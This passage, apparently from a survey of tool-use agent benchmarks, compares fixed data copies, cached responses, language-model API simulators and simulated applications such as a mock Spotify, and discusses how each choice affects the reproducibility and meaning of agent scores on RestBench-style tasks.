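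With a fixed copy of TMDB's data, the director of DiCaprio's latest film and Sofia Coppola's film credits would stay the same, so scorers could use reference answers without updating them for each new film. They would still have to decide whether to count short films in Coppola's total.

Such a copy would lose some of the difficulty of the real TMDB. Coppola's credits included an announced film that she had not made. A rule against incomplete records could remove entries like that, leaving the agent an easier list to count. The question about "today's" most trending film would become a question about the date of the copy.

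StableToolBench stores responses instead of a whole database, so a request that no one has made before may have no stored response. CodeTool dropped about 24% of its test tasks after running into this problem. In RestBench, two agents might search for "Summertime Sadness" in slightly different words, and a cache that recognised only one version would unfairly penalise the agent that used the other.

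MirrorAPI addresses these gaps with a language model trained to imitate API responses. It can answer requests that aren't in a cache, but its answers may differ from the real service's. This would be a particular concern for the *Witcher* task, in which RestGPT made up a show's id, because a simulator that returned a plausible episode for any id could hide the mistake.

Spotify tasks also require a service that keeps track of the agent's changes. If an agent creates a playlist and adds three songs, a later request for the playlist's contents should return those songs. A collection of stored responses can't guarantee this, because the correct response depends on what the agent did earlier.

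#### Simulating the application

A simulated application can track an agent's changes and return to the same starting state before every run. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for interaction between agents and users, includes a simulated Spotify. In one example, the user asks how many playlists they have. The agent reads the documentation, finds the login function, gets an access token and requests the playlist library page by page.

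The user in the example then corrects the request and asks instead for the number of songs in their library. Because the simulated account has separate libraries for songs, albums and playlists, the agent asks which one the user means. Researchers can repeat this exchange without worrying that someone has changed the account or that Spotify has removed an endpoint.

But the simulation has its own endpoints. Its login address is /spotify/auth/token, and the agent gets playlists by calling show_playlist_library. A high score would show that a model can learn and use this version of Spotify, but not that it can follow RestBench's gold paths or use the real API.

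A simulator built for RestBench could reproduce the 40 original endpoints and their 2023 behaviour. That would make "Love Mariah" solvable by its original path again and keep the scoring conditions stable. Someone would have to build and test all its functions, including errors for bad ids. Researchers would still need to test agents on the live service to see how they handle changes like those of February 2026.

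Papers also need to state clearly which kind of service they used. *DeepAgent* (2025), which tests a general-purpose agent on RestBench, describes the Spotify half as "simulating a Spotify music player" with 40 "local tools", whereas Song and colleagues used the real service. A local tool could be a small program that sends requests to Spotify, or it could return data without contacting Spotify. Spotify's changes could affect the score only if the tools contact Spotify. Otherwise, the score is for a different environment from the one in the original experiments.
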